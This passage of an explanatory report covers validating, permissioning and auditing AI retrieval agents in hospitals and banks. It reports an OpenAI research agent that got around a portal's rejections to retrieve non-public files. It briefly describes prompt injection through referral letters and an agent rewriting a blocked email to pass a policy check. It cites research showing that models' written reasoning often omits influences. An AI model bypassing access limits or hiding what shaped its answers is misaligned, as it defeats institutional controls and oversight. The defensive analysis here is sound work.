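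If an agent makes no serious errors in 300 cases, its true error rate could still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean run of 300 would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

When a test finds no serious errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the serious error rate. The bound is about 3% for 100 cases and about 5% for 60. One serious error in 300 cases raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

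This is a demanding test. An agent that makes serious errors in 0.5% of cases would get through 300 cases without one only 22% of the time. The Munich agent made clinically significant errors on 7% of questions, so it would almost certainly fail. But the specialists there also had clinically significant disagreements on 2.6% of questions, so they might well fail too. A hospital that sets a limit of 1% should either define "serious" more narrowly or find out how often its own staff make serious errors.

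The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, but questions about the same chart are not, because one badly indexed document can spoil all the answers. If a hospital asks five questions about each of 60 patients, and results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 questions carry about as much information as 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 167 independent ones. The upper bound is then closer to 1.8%. It is better to use more charts and ask fewer questions about each.

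### Comparing two sites

It takes more questions to show that an agent works better at one site than another. Suppose its true accuracy is 95% at one hospital and 90% at another. The institution wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The standard formula for the number of questions per site is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)² = 431

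The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 435 questions per site. With only 100 per site, the test would miss this difference about three times in four. A hospital group may not need all 870 questions if it only needs to know whether the agent passes at each site, not which site is better.

### How an average hides a failing department

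Suppose 5% of a hospital's questions come from its cancer department. The agent is right 60% of the time there and 96% of the time everywhere else. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 60% = 94.2%

The hospital might be happy with 94.2%, even though cancer doctors would get a wrong answer to two questions in five.

Breaking down the results by department helps only if each department has enough questions. A proportional sample of 300 questions would include 15 from the cancer department. If the agent got 9 of them right, its true accuracy there could plausibly be from 36% to 80%. If it made no serious errors on the 15, its serious error rate there could still plausibly be as high as 18%.

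Asking 300 questions in each of ten departments would take 3,000 in total, and few hospitals have the resources for that. A reasonable compromise is to ask 300 in each department where a missed fact is most dangerous and 60 in each of the others. With ten departments, the agent may score badly in one or two by chance, so the hospital should retest it there with new questions before drawing conclusions. Banks can do the same with branches, loan types and files from acquired banks.

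### Running the agent silently

A reference set is based on old records and questions someone thought of in advance. The next step is a silent trial, which *STEP* (2026) defines as running an unchanging AI system on live clinical data while clinicians can't see its output. The output therefore can't affect care.

Silent trials sometimes reveal large problems. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants had a blocked kidney. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

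A prediction model can run in the background, but an agent needs a question. Doctors could submit questions as they arise and look up the answers as usual, while reviewers hide the agent's answers and later compare them with the doctors'. The test is easier at a bank whose staff already list the exceptions in each file, because the agent can go through the same files.

The two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many exceptions both staff and the agent missed. Suppose staff find 40 real exceptions in a month and the agent finds 36, with 30 on both lists. Staff found 30 of the agent's 36, or five in six. If they also found five in six of all exceptions, there were 48 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so both missed about 2, and the agent's recall is 36 / 48 = 0.75. This method undercounts missed exceptions and overstates recall if the same exceptions are hard for both, as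 they probably are when a scan is unreadable.

Hospitals have to work out many of the details of silent evaluations themselves. *STEP* cites a review that counted 75 such evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that there is no formal guidance on how to run one.

### When to test again

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that providers release new models, organisations adjust prompts, and document collections change. Any of these changes can make an earlier test result out of date, so an institution should write down in advance which ones require a retest.

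| Change | What could go wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt or search settings | The agent leaves out different facts | The whole reference set |
| New record system | Searches look in fields that have moved | The whole set, plus records created in the new system |
| Merger or acquisition | The agent doesn't know the other institution's forms and terms | A new sample of the acquired records |
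| New template or policy | The agent reads the wrong section or applies an old rule | New questions on the affected documents |

NHS England's tests show why an agent needs retesting even after a model upgrade. When NHS England replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the summaries became more complete and concise but less readable. Adding a few sentences that told the model to write as a senior consultant also made the summaries more complete.

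Scheduled tests are also useful because some changes are hard to notice. NHS England added an invented disease to the notes halfway through a four-week period, but its automated scores didn't fall until the team removed the symptoms and other context from those patients' notes. The scores may have held up partly because the model could summarise notes about an unfamiliar disease. But the disease was also unfamiliar to the judge, which might therefore have missed mistakes. All these tests used synthetic notes, and the judge had not been calibrated.

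NHS England also warns that many small changes can add up to a large one. An institution should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally approved as well as with the previous one.

Retests can reuse the same questions, which makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old version of the agent got 285 of 300 questions right and the new one gets 276. If the two versions answered different sets of questions, a drop from 95% to 92% could easily be chance. But if they answered the same questions, and 12 answers went from right to wrong while only 3 went from wrong to right, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 4% of the time.

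When an institution reuses test questions, developers may start adjusting the agent to suit them. In Hong Kong's supervised bank trials, the banks typically held back about 10% of their data for a final test, according to HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025). An institution can hold back some questions in the same way and replace others with questions about newer records.

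### What hospitals and banks have reported

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by Singapore's media development authority, ran a pilot in 2025 that paired 17 organisations with 16 outside testing firms. Each pair tested an application that was live or about to go live. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* concludes that nobody had the right test data ready, and that testing intermediate steps is necessary for agents.

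The pilot includes one of the more detailed public accounts from a bank. Standard Chartered tested a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients from their data and the bank's market views. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025), the bank spent about 100 hours on the test and the consultancy PwC about 520, while the language models cost only a few hundred dollars. The test used synthetic client profiles, which took experts a lot of time to write. Experts were hard to get, and contracts and internal risk reviews caused considerable delay.

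HKMA found a similar pattern at Hong Kong's banks, where preparing data often took at least as much time and money as tuning the model. These accounts are useful for planning, but neither covers an agent that searches client files for exceptions. The scores from Standard Chartered and Changi are confidential, so other institutions can't tell how accurate the tools were.

Published hospital tests may also leave out the most relevant records. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) evaluates an agent platform in use at a Japanese university hospital. The evaluation used public benchmarks, hospital documents and synthetic data, but no patient data, and ran each of five demonstration scenarios once. The hospital may have done other tests privately, but the published ones don't measure how well the agents find facts in its patients' charts.

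The shared programmes may produce more results. Singapore's pilot became a permanent testing programme in July 2025, and in October 2026 MHRA announced a third phase of its own programme, with funding for several years.

### Small institutions and restrictive vendors

Many institutions lack the resources to validate an agent locally, which is the strongest objection to local validation. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 US hospitals that used predictive models. It found that 61% evaluated accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to do either. Agents are probably harder to test than these models, because a hospital can often check a prediction against what later happened to the patient, whereas building a reference set for an agent requires experts to read charts.

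If two experts each spend 10 minutes on a question, 300 questions take 100 hours of their time, not counting the time to settle disagreements and score answers. A large hospital can manage that, and large banks usually have staff who validate models. A community bank with two people in credit review would struggle to find the time, especially if it had to repeat the work after every model update.

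A small bank could start with 60 questions about the most costly exceptions. This would take about 20 hours, and if the agent made no serious errors, the upper bound on its serious error rate would be 5%. The bank could also restrict the agent to answering only those questions. Small institutions can share question lists, scoring instructions and software, but each has to work out the answers from its own records.

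Vendors can make testing harder by hiding an agent's searches, changing the model without notice or forbidding customers to publish results. At Changi, the testers could score individual facts because the hospital changed its prompt to list them separately, but a buyer may not be able to do this with a finished product. Before signing a contract, a buyer should therefore ask for a test version, a log of searches and advance notice of model changes. It should also ask to keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one.

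A small buyer may get none of these. If the contract allows it, its staff can still type the 60 questions into the ordinary product and compare the answers with the files. This will show how often the agent missed a document, but not why.

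## Whose permissions should an agent have, and what may it read?

An agent should usually have access only to the records its task requires, and no more access than the person it works for. Security teams call this least privilege and have long applied it to people and ordinary software, but it is harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own searches. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an organisation can set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

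### Three ways to give an agent access

In the earlier example, a doctor wants to know whether a patient has ever reacted to penicillin. The hospital can connect an agent to the patient's chart in three ways.

| Arrangement | What the agent can read | What the log shows | What the log hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Everything the doctor can open | The doctor's name | Whether the doctor or the agent read a note |
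| Broad service account | Everything the account can open, often the whole record system | The agent's name | Which person asked |
| Delegated access | Only what the doctor, the agent and the task all allow | Both names and the task | Whether the doctor had a good reason to ask |

The quickest option to set up is to let the agent use a person's login. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes giving agents one's own passwords as common practice. It warns that this leaves nobody clearly accountable, which matters especially for financial transactions and health information. If the log shows that a doctor opened 400 notes in a minute, a privacy officer can guess that software did it, but 4 notes in a minute could be the doctor or the agent. The agent can also prescribe drugs and send messages under the doctor's login, neither of which it needs to do to answer a question.

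A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. IT staff like such accounts because they keep working when an employee leaves. But one account has to serve every user, so it can usually open more records than any single user can. A receptionist might then get a psychiatrist's notes through the agent, because the record system checks only the service account's permissions. The agent's own software can check what the receptionist may see, but then one bug in that software can expose the whole record system. Service accounts also often rely on a fixed key that works for anyone who obtains it. NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in settings files and logs.

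BNY's "digital employees" improve on an anonymous service account because a human manager is accountable for each one's work. But a reviewer can't tell from the manager's name who asked a particular question.

Delegated access means that the agent acts with the permissions of the person it serves, and the system identifies both. With a short-lived credential, it could work like this:

1. The doctor logs in as usual and opens the patient's chart.
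2. The agent proves its own identity to the hospital's authorisation server, the software that grants access.
3. The server issues a credential that names the doctor and the agent, allows reading of that one chart, and expires after 10 minutes.
4. The record system checks the credential at every request and refuses anything outside it.

Suppose a doctor can open 40,000 charts and write prescriptions, and the hospital lets the agent read notes, lab results and medication lists but not change anything. The agent's credential would then let it read those three kinds of record in one patient's chart. A ten-minute limit on the credential would normally be long enough for a system like Scout, which answers half its tasks within 40 seconds. A thief who stole the credential could read only those records, and only until it expired.

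If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, it should pass on less access than it has. For example, a second agent that just looks up lab results needs access only to lab results.

Delegated access doesn't stop people from misusing access they legitimately have. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *PHIPA Decision 298* (2025) concerns a physician whose hospitals reported that he had searched a shared record system for newborn boys and then contacted their parents to offer circumcisions through his private practice. An agent with all of that physician's permissions could compile a list of newborn boys from a one-sentence request. Limiting the agent's credential to a single chart would prevent this, because the agent couldn't search across patients.

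*Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an Imprivata survey in which 35% of health organisations run agents under "delegated clinical identity", 16% use service accounts alone and 46% use a mix. "Delegated clinical identity" could cover both a borrowed login and a properly limited credential, so the 35% doesn't show how many hospitals can tell a doctor's actions from an agent's.

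### Roles and attributes

A credential can only be as precise as the access rules behind it. Most institutions start with role-based control, which attaches permissions to a job. Every ward nurse can open the charts on the ward system, and every credit analyst can open credit files. This is easy to understand and audit, but people in the same job don't all need the same records. Employees also tend to accumulate permissions as they change jobs. Someone who moves from lending to compliance may keep the old ones and gain new ones.

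Attribute-based control decides who can read a record using facts about the person, the record and the situation. A hospital might let a doctor read a patient's chart if the doctor is on the care team and the patient is currently in hospital. A bank might let an employee read a client's file if the client is in the employee's portfolio and the file isn't part of a confidential deal. These rules suit agents well because the hospital can add the agent's task as another attribute, so an agent answering a question about allergies can't read billing disputes.

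Attribute-based rules fail when the attributes are wrong. If nobody adds the weekend doctor to the care team, the rule denies access to the only doctor present. A role-based rule would have allowed that doctor to read the record. Institutions can combine the two, using roles to set the outer limit on access and attributes to narrow it.

### An index that reveals a locked file

Even good access rules can stop protecting a bank's files when it builds a search index for RAG. Suppose the bank uses a service account to load 10,000 documents into the index. One is a memo, which only six people may open, about a haulage company's secret plan to sell its warehouses. A credit analyst who isn't one of the six asks why the company's borrowing rose in May.

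The software compares the question with every passage in the index and returns the five closest, two of which come from the memo. The model reads all five and answers that the company borrowed money to repair its warehouses before selling them. When the analyst selects the citation, the document system blocks access to the memo, but the analyst already knows about the sale. Without the citation, the analyst wouldn't even know that the information was confidential.

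The bank can prevent this by having the software work out which documents the analyst may open and search only those. The software can also search everything and then discard the passages the analyst may not open. This also protects the memo, provided the software discards those passages before the model reads them. Checking the finished answer is much less reliable, because the model may have put the secret in its own words.

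Filtering after the search has another cost, which is that it can leave the model with too little to read. Suppose a user may open 10% of the documents and the search returns the 20 closest passages. If restricted passages are as likely to match as any others, an average of 2 passages survive the filter. The chance that none survive is

0.9²⁰ = 0.12

So in about one search in eight, the agent would get nothing and might report that the bank has no relevant documents. Fetching 44 passages instead of 20 would cut this to about one in 100. Filtering before the search avoids the problem, because all 20 passages come from documents the user may open.

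Filtering before the search relies on the index's own copy of the permissions, which can be out of date. If the bank refreshes that copy every night, an analyst who leaves a deal team at ten in the morning can search the team's files for the rest of the day. The safest design is to filter before the search and then check each passage against the permissions in the live document system before the model reads it. The bank also has to protect whatever the agent makes from the documents. If the agent saves a summary of a client file, only people who may open every source document should be able to read it.

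None of this fully solves the problem, raised by Booth and colleagues, of deciding whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from many sources. An analyst might have permission to open travel bookings, meeting calendars and legal invoices, none of which mentions a takeover. An agent that reads all of them could work out that one is coming, yet a filter that checks documents one at a time would let them all through. Limiting how many systems the agent can search for one task would reduce the risk but make the agent less useful.

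### Why agents make old permission mistakes worse

Large institutions make many permission mistakes, and most do little harm because nobody comes across them. Suppose a bank has a million files and has accidentally given all staff access to 50 confidential ones. An employee who opens 5,000 files a year, chosen at random, would come across one of the 50 about once every four years. An agent's search compares every question with all million files, so it can find one of the 50 the first time someone asks a question that matches it.

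People also tend to stop reading when they realise a file isn't meant for them. An agent will keep reading unless someone has designed it to stop, and NIST warns that agents with broad access may use data or tools that nobody expected them to use. An institution should therefore look for files with overly broad permissions before it connects an agent. One way is to log in as an ordinary employee and use the agent's own search to ask about salaries, disciplinary cases and pending deals.

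### The Ontario note-taker

A privacy breach at an Ontario hospital shows how software can turn a previously harmless mistake into a disclosure. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes what the hospital reported.

A physician who left the hospital in June 2023 had used his personal email address, against hospital policy, for a group that held regular online meetings about liver patients. The organiser didn't remove him from the invitation when he left, so it stayed in his personal calendar for more than a year. According to Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, closing his hospital email account didn't affect the invitation, and he did not attend the meetings after he left.

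In September 2024, he installed Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool, on his own device. On 23 September, the tool found the meeting link in his calendar, joined the meeting and recorded it without notice. The doctors discussed seven patients, and the transcript included names, diagnoses and treatment. The tool automatically emailed everyone on the invitation a summary and access to the transcript, which is how the hospital found out.

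The email was addressed to 65 people. When the hospital told them to delete it, 53 replied that they had done so or had never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital asked the physician to get Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't respond. The commissioner's office said that the hospital should have asked the company directly.

The note-taker was closer to a fixed automation than to an agent like Scout, and it searched a calendar instead of patient records. The case is still relevant because the access was old but valid, so no one had to steal a password. The outdated invitation had apparently caused no breach for 15 months because the physician didn't use it.

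The hospital's response included new training and a firewall that blocks such tools on its premises. Neither would have stopped this breach, because the physician no longer worked there and the tool didn't run on the hospital's network. Two of the commissioner's recommendations fit the case better. The first was to audit whether departing staff lose all access, including calendar invitations. The second was to require the host of any online meeting about patients to admit each participant by hand, which would have given the host a chance to notice the note-taker.

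### Information barriers in banks

A bank that advises a company on a takeover knows things that would move the company's share price. An information barrier keeps that knowledge from the bank's traders, salespeople and research analysts, who might otherwise trade on it or pass it to clients. Compliance staff keep a list of who is working on each deal. They can add someone whose expertise the deal team needs, and that person then faces limits on trading and on what they can discuss.

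Role-based control suits these barriers poorly, because two bankers with the same job title may be working on different deals. The agent's permissions have to follow the deal list and change when it does. The simplest protection is a separate index for each deal, so that a faulty filter can't mix one deal's documents with another's. The agent also shouldn't retain information from one task to the next, or it might use a deal banker's documents to answer a trader.

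Even a refusal can leak information. If a trader asks about a company and the agent replies that some documents about it are restricted, the trader may infer that a deal is under way. The agent should answer as it would if the restricted documents didn't exist.

An agent that can't read restricted files will get some answers wrong. Suppose a bank employee asks which exceptions a client's file contains, and the client has a loan above the policy limit. A senior committee approved the loan as part of a confidential acquisition, so the approval is in the deal file. The agent can't see that file, so it reports the loan as an exception. The employee can't resolve this by asking colleagues, because the question might expose the deal. The bank could send such cases to compliance staff, who can see both sides of the information barrier. This advice is based on how these barriers work for people,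 as there is little public evidence on how well agents respect them.

### Emergency override in hospitals

Hospitals put extra restrictions on some records, such as psychiatric notes and the charts of their own employees. They can't lock these completely, because an unconscious patient may need treatment from a doctor who has never seen them. Many record systems therefore have an emergency override, often called "break the glass". The doctor gives a reason, gets access immediately, and knows that someone may review the decision later.

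The override relies on a person pausing to give a reason under their own name. An agent can write a plausible reason for every chart, so hospitals shouldn't let agents use the override themselves. The doctor should decide whether to use it, and the hospital can then extend the agent's credential to the restricted notes for that one task and log the access under both the doctor's and the agent's names.

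But the doctor has to know there is something to open. Suppose the only description of a patient's penicillin reaction is in a discharge summary from a psychiatric ward. An agent that can't read the summary may answer that it found no recorded reaction. That answer is more dangerous than no answer if the doctor thinks the agent searched the whole chart.

A hospital can reduce this risk by having the agent state that it didn't search restricted notes. Such a notice is usually acceptable in a hospital but not in a bank. It shouldn't name the type of note, because the fact that someone has psychiatric notes is private. If the notice appears only when restricted notes exist, it reveals that the patient has some. Showing it on every answer would avoid this, but doctors would probably learn to ignore it. For a question about drug reactions, showing the notice only when restricted notes exist is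 probably worth the loss of privacy.

### What tight filters cost

Filters also limit an agent's recall. If 10 notes in a chart mention a reaction and the agent can't read 2 of them, its recall can't exceed 0.80, however good its search is. A hospital can easily miss this limit if it tests the agent from an account with full access. In that test, the agent might find 9 of the 10 notes, including both restricted ones, but it would find only 7 for a doctor who lacks that access. Testers should run the agent with the permissions of the people who will use it.

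Privacy rules often favour narrow access, and HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, has a "minimum necessary" rule for many uses of records. When an agent helps a doctor treat a patient, though, it is reasonable to limit strictly which charts it can open but let it read more within that patient's chart. Most of the risk of mass disclosure comes from access to many patients' charts, while a drug reaction that the agent might miss is usually recorded in the patient's own. A hospital could also let the agent read allergies and current medications even where it restricts the rest of the chart.

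### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text inside a document that a model mistakes for an instruction. A model receives the user's question, the institution's instructions and the retrieved documents all as text, and can't always tell which parts to obey. Hospitals and banks constantly receive text from outside, such as referral letters, patient messages and client emails, so someone without a login can get text to an agent that is logged in. Bettelheim reports experts' warnings that an outsider could take over a doctor's agent this way, then use it to look up sensitive information and move between clinical systems.

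Delegated access doesn't contain the damage by itself. If the doctor can open 40,000 charts and the agent has all the doctor's permissions, so does whoever controls the agent. Tighter limits help more:

- With access to a single chart or client file, the agent can't reach anyone else's records.
- If the agent can only read, it can't change a prescription or make a payment.
- An agent with no way to send information out, including through web searches, can't pass on what it reads.
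- A credential that expires within minutes leaves little time for misuse.

None of these limits prevents a false answer. Text in a referral letter could still lead the agent to leave out an allergy, and the doctor would have to check the chart to notice the omission.

Asking a person to approve each step protects records less than it seems to. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who get too many requests click "allow" without reading them. It compares this to attacks that send someone login requests until they accept one. People would get fewer requests if they approved a short plan at the start of a task and were asked again only when the agent needed something outside it.

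Agents can also exceed their limits without an attacker. Brinsa describes an OpenAI research agent that was studying medicine spending in Australia in June. When a government statistics portal kept rejecting its requests, the agent found another way in, retrieved non-public files and, according to the agency, wrote records to an internal server. Officials said it did not appear to have taken personal data. Institutions should therefore enforce limits in the record system as well as in the agent's instructions, and remove forgotten accounts and keys that an agent might find.

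### Standards for agent identity

Much of the technology for delegated access already exists. Booth and colleagues and NIST list standards that developers could combine, including these:

| Standard | What it could do for an agent |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Lets a person grant a program limited access without sharing a password |
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program its own cryptographic identity |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Lets a credential specify detailed permissions, such as reading one chart |
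| DPoP | Makes a stolen credential harder to use, because the user must also prove possession of a secret key |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across several systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Applies attribute-based rules and updates them when something changes |

NIST is still working out how to combine them. Its February paper proposed a project to build and document a working example. By November, the paper had received more than 600 formal responses, but the project was still at the planning stage, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Meanwhile, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting access tokens, the digital credentials that programs present to each other. In October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

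The proposed project covers agents that gather information as they work, but excludes RAG. It would therefore give no direct guidance on the locked-file problem to a hospital or bank with an ordinary document chatbot, even though such a chatbot can also leak a restricted memo. The project would also start with agents inside an organisation, leaving out those from untrusted outside sources, such as the Ontario note-taker.

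Industry groups are working on the same problem. The Coalition for Secure AI published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) in March. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) describes the foundation's response to a separate NIST request for advice. That response builds on a white paper from October 2025.

Six security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK gave broader advice in May, when they jointly released the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). One recommendation, as summarised by CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, is not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also tells organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks.

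It isn't clear whether searching a chart for drug reactions is low-risk. The agent doesn't change the record, so it is safer than one that orders drugs, but a doctor who relies on a wrong answer could still give a patient a dangerous drug. A hospital could start with questions whose answers staff already check, such as those on a pre-surgery form, and widen the agent's access only after it has passed tests on the hospital's own records.

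## What must an audit trail record?

A log is needed to show which records an agent read and for whom, because access limits only control which records it can read. Hospitals and banks already log access to records, typically listing the user, record, time and action, such as "Dr Ortiz, patient 553018, 09:14, viewed". If the entry looks odd, a privacy officer can ask Dr Ortiz why she opened the chart.

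An ordinary audit entry shows only that someone or something opened a chart, which is too little for an agent. Suppose Dr Ortiz asks an agent whether her patient has ever reacted to penicillin. The agent reports no reaction, and the patient then has a severe one. The agent might have searched only the last two years, missed a note that nobody had indexed, or found the note and misread it. The hospital would fix each of these problems differently, but it can't tell from the entry which one happened.

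*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between actions that appear in a log and actions that a reviewer can reconstruct from it. If a log notes a database call but omits the query and the results, a reviewer can see that the call happened but can't reconstruct it. The paper also points out that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If a hospital lets agents search only the charts of patients the doctor is treating, and the log doesn't name the doctor, nobody can check any entry against that rule.

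### A full entry

Here is an invented entry that would let the hospital investigate Dr Ortiz's question.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 09:14:07 to 09:14:46 |
| Person | Dr Lena Ortiz, ward 6, staff number 20417 |
| Agent | Chart search, release 3.2, acting for Dr Ortiz with credential 7F3A (read-only, patient 553018, expires 09:24) |
| Stated purpose | Treatment: choosing an antibiotic |
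| Prompt | "Has this patient ever reacted to penicillin?", with version 12 of the hospital's standing instructions |
| Searches run | (1) Allergy field. (2) Notes from the last two years, "penicillin reaction". (3) Notes from all years, "amoxicillin rash" |
| Documents returned | (1) Empty field. (2) Note 8841, version 1, and note 9120, version 2. (3) Note 3307, version 1 |
| Documents used | Note 3307, version 1 (cited) |
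| Model version | Requested: "chart-model". Reported by the provider: "chart-model, 14 October 2026" |
| Answer | "A nurse recorded a rash after amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, on 12 May 2019. The allergy field is empty." |
| What the person did | Opened note 3307 at 09:15:20, ordered doxycycline at 09:17:02, did not update the allergy field |

The entry includes two model names because a provider can change the model behind a name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool that records both names for this reason. The tool also saves everything the software sends to the model at each step, so researchers don't have to guess from the answer what the agent saw.

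"Documents used" is the least certain field. The software can record which notes it gave the model and which ones the answer cites, but not which ones influenced the answer. "Documents cited" is a safer label.

The log should also include failed steps. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that rewrote an email after a policy check blocked it, then got a person's approval. If the log holds only the email that was sent, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent passed the check the first time or tried to get around it. For an agent that only reads records, the equivalent is trying a different search for the same thing after the record system refuses the first.

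A bank's entry would need much the same fields, plus the version of the policy manual. If the bank changes its loan limit in June, an exception the agent reported in May could look like a mistake in July.

### AuditEvent

FHIR has a format for logging events, called AuditEvent, and a separate one for recording where data came from. HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, describes an AuditEvent in *Resource AuditEvent* as a record of who did what, where, when and why. "Agent" in FHIR means any participant, including a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so one AuditEvent can list both Dr Ortiz and the AI agent and mark her as the person who started the request. It also has fields for the patient, the purpose, the records involved and whether the action succeeded.

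IHE, a group that publishes detailed instructions for using health data standards, explains in *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* how to fill in these fields from an access credential. Even the minimal pattern records the user, the program, the user's role and the purpose. It also records the credential's ID number, so a reviewer could find every search an agent made with one short-lived credential and see them as a single task.

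Neither the minimal nor the comprehensive pattern has a place for the credential's scope, which is what the credential allowed the program to do. A reviewer could see that the agent read a psychiatric note but would have to look elsewhere to learn whether the credential permitted that. IHE lets institutions record more than its patterns require, and they should record the scope when the program is an agent.

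AuditEvent has no dedicated fields for the prompt, the model version, the answer or what the doctor did next. A developer can record these in its general-purpose detail fields, but two vendors may do so differently. A hospital with both products would then struggle to search their logs together.

AuditEvent's treatment of searches is a bigger problem. HL7 advises that servers store the search request but not the contents of the results, because a reviewer can find them by running the search again. This avoids a second copy of sensitive data and is sensible when the records don't change. But if an agent reads a note on Monday and a nurse corrects it on Tuesday, a reviewer who repeats the search on Wednesday will see the corrected text and may wrongly conclude that the agent misread the note. Storing the ID and version of each returned note would solve this without copying the text, as long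 as the record system keeps old versions, which FHIR doesn't require.

### Provenance

A Provenance record describes how a piece of data came to exist. HL7's *Resource Provenance* includes an "on behalf of" field, which in the current draft can name a person or an organisation but not a device, the category FHIR uses for software. The field can therefore show that an agent worked for a doctor, but not that it worked for another agent.

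Every Provenance record has to point to something that an activity created or changed. Provenance fits well when the agent writes a summary and Dr Ortiz saves it to the chart, but if she only reads the answer and closes the window, the chart usually contains nothing new to point to. The latest draft adds guidance on describing things that nobody has saved yet, but the format's main purpose is still to explain data in the chart, and most questions to a search agent add no data to the chart.

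HL7's draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* adapts these formats to AI. Its simpler method labels data as influenced by AI. The fuller method uses Provenance to record the model, the prompt, the source documents and the person who verified the output. A hospital that discovers a fault in a model could then find everything the model had helped to write. The guide covers only data that AI produces or alters, so it too leaves out answers that nobody saves.

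The guide also relies on the software that produced the data to declare that it used AI. The latest build, on HL7's development site, is still marked "not an authorized publication".

Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) reports that a developer at an August meeting about the guide described his system, which is in live use at two German practices with about ten doctors. The system transcribes speech, removes identifying details, has a language model suggest entries for the record, and saves them once a doctor approves. The guide doesn't yet explain how to record such a chain of models, so his team saves the transcript separately with its own Provenance record. This is a good solution because a reviewer can see whether an error came from the transcription or the language model.

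### Why a rerun may give a different answer

An investigator needs most of this logging because asking the agent the same question again may produce a different answer. The chart or the doctor's permissions may have changed, the hospital may have rebuilt its search index, or the provider may have replaced the model.

The same model can give different answers to the same text. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always pick the most probable word, which should produce the same answer every time. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by giving Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers. All began with the same 102 tokens (words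 or parts of words), but then some said that the physicist Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and others said "New York City".

The answers differed because servers group requests from several users to save time. The size of the group slightly changes how the computer rounds its calculations, which occasionally changes the word the model chooses. After the researchers rewrote the relevant code, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. A hospital that runs its own model could do the same, but one that rents a model usually can't control how the provider groups requests.

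The differences in that test were harmless, but a different word early in an agent's work can lead to a different search and so to different notes. In the Keio test, the model got one lab value wrong in half its runs, so an investigator who reran that question once would have had an even chance of getting the right answer and concluding that nothing was wrong with the agent. A rerun shows what an agent tends to do, but to find out what the agent did on 3 November, the hospital needs the searches, results and answer it saved that day.

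### Whether to trust the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log this reasoning, including plans the agent rejected and how the retrieved information influenced its decisions. Logging it is worth doing, but a reviewer shouldn't treat the reasoning as a reliable account of why the model gave its answer.

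Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought it was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so an honest account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. One kind of hint told the model that the answer came from unauthorised access to a system, which an auditor would want to know. Claude mentioned that hint 41% of the time and R1 19%.

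Both models are now old, and the test used quiz questions with planted hints rather than chart searches. Written reasoning may also be more reliable when a model has to work through steps to get the answer, such as counting days of treatment. Still, the result is a good reason not to close an investigation just because the model's reasoning looks sensible. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it didn't mention the hint, so even a detailed explanation can leave out something that influenced the answer.

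Nian and colleagues point out that logs in general record each step but not what it relied on. An investigator can test whether an answer relied on a particular document by rerunning the question several times with and without it. If the agent reports the 2019 rash in all ten runs with note 3307 and in none without it, the answer almost certainly depended on that note. If it reports the rash either way, it is using another source or making the rash up. The test works only if the hospital has saved what the model originally received.

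### Finding misuse

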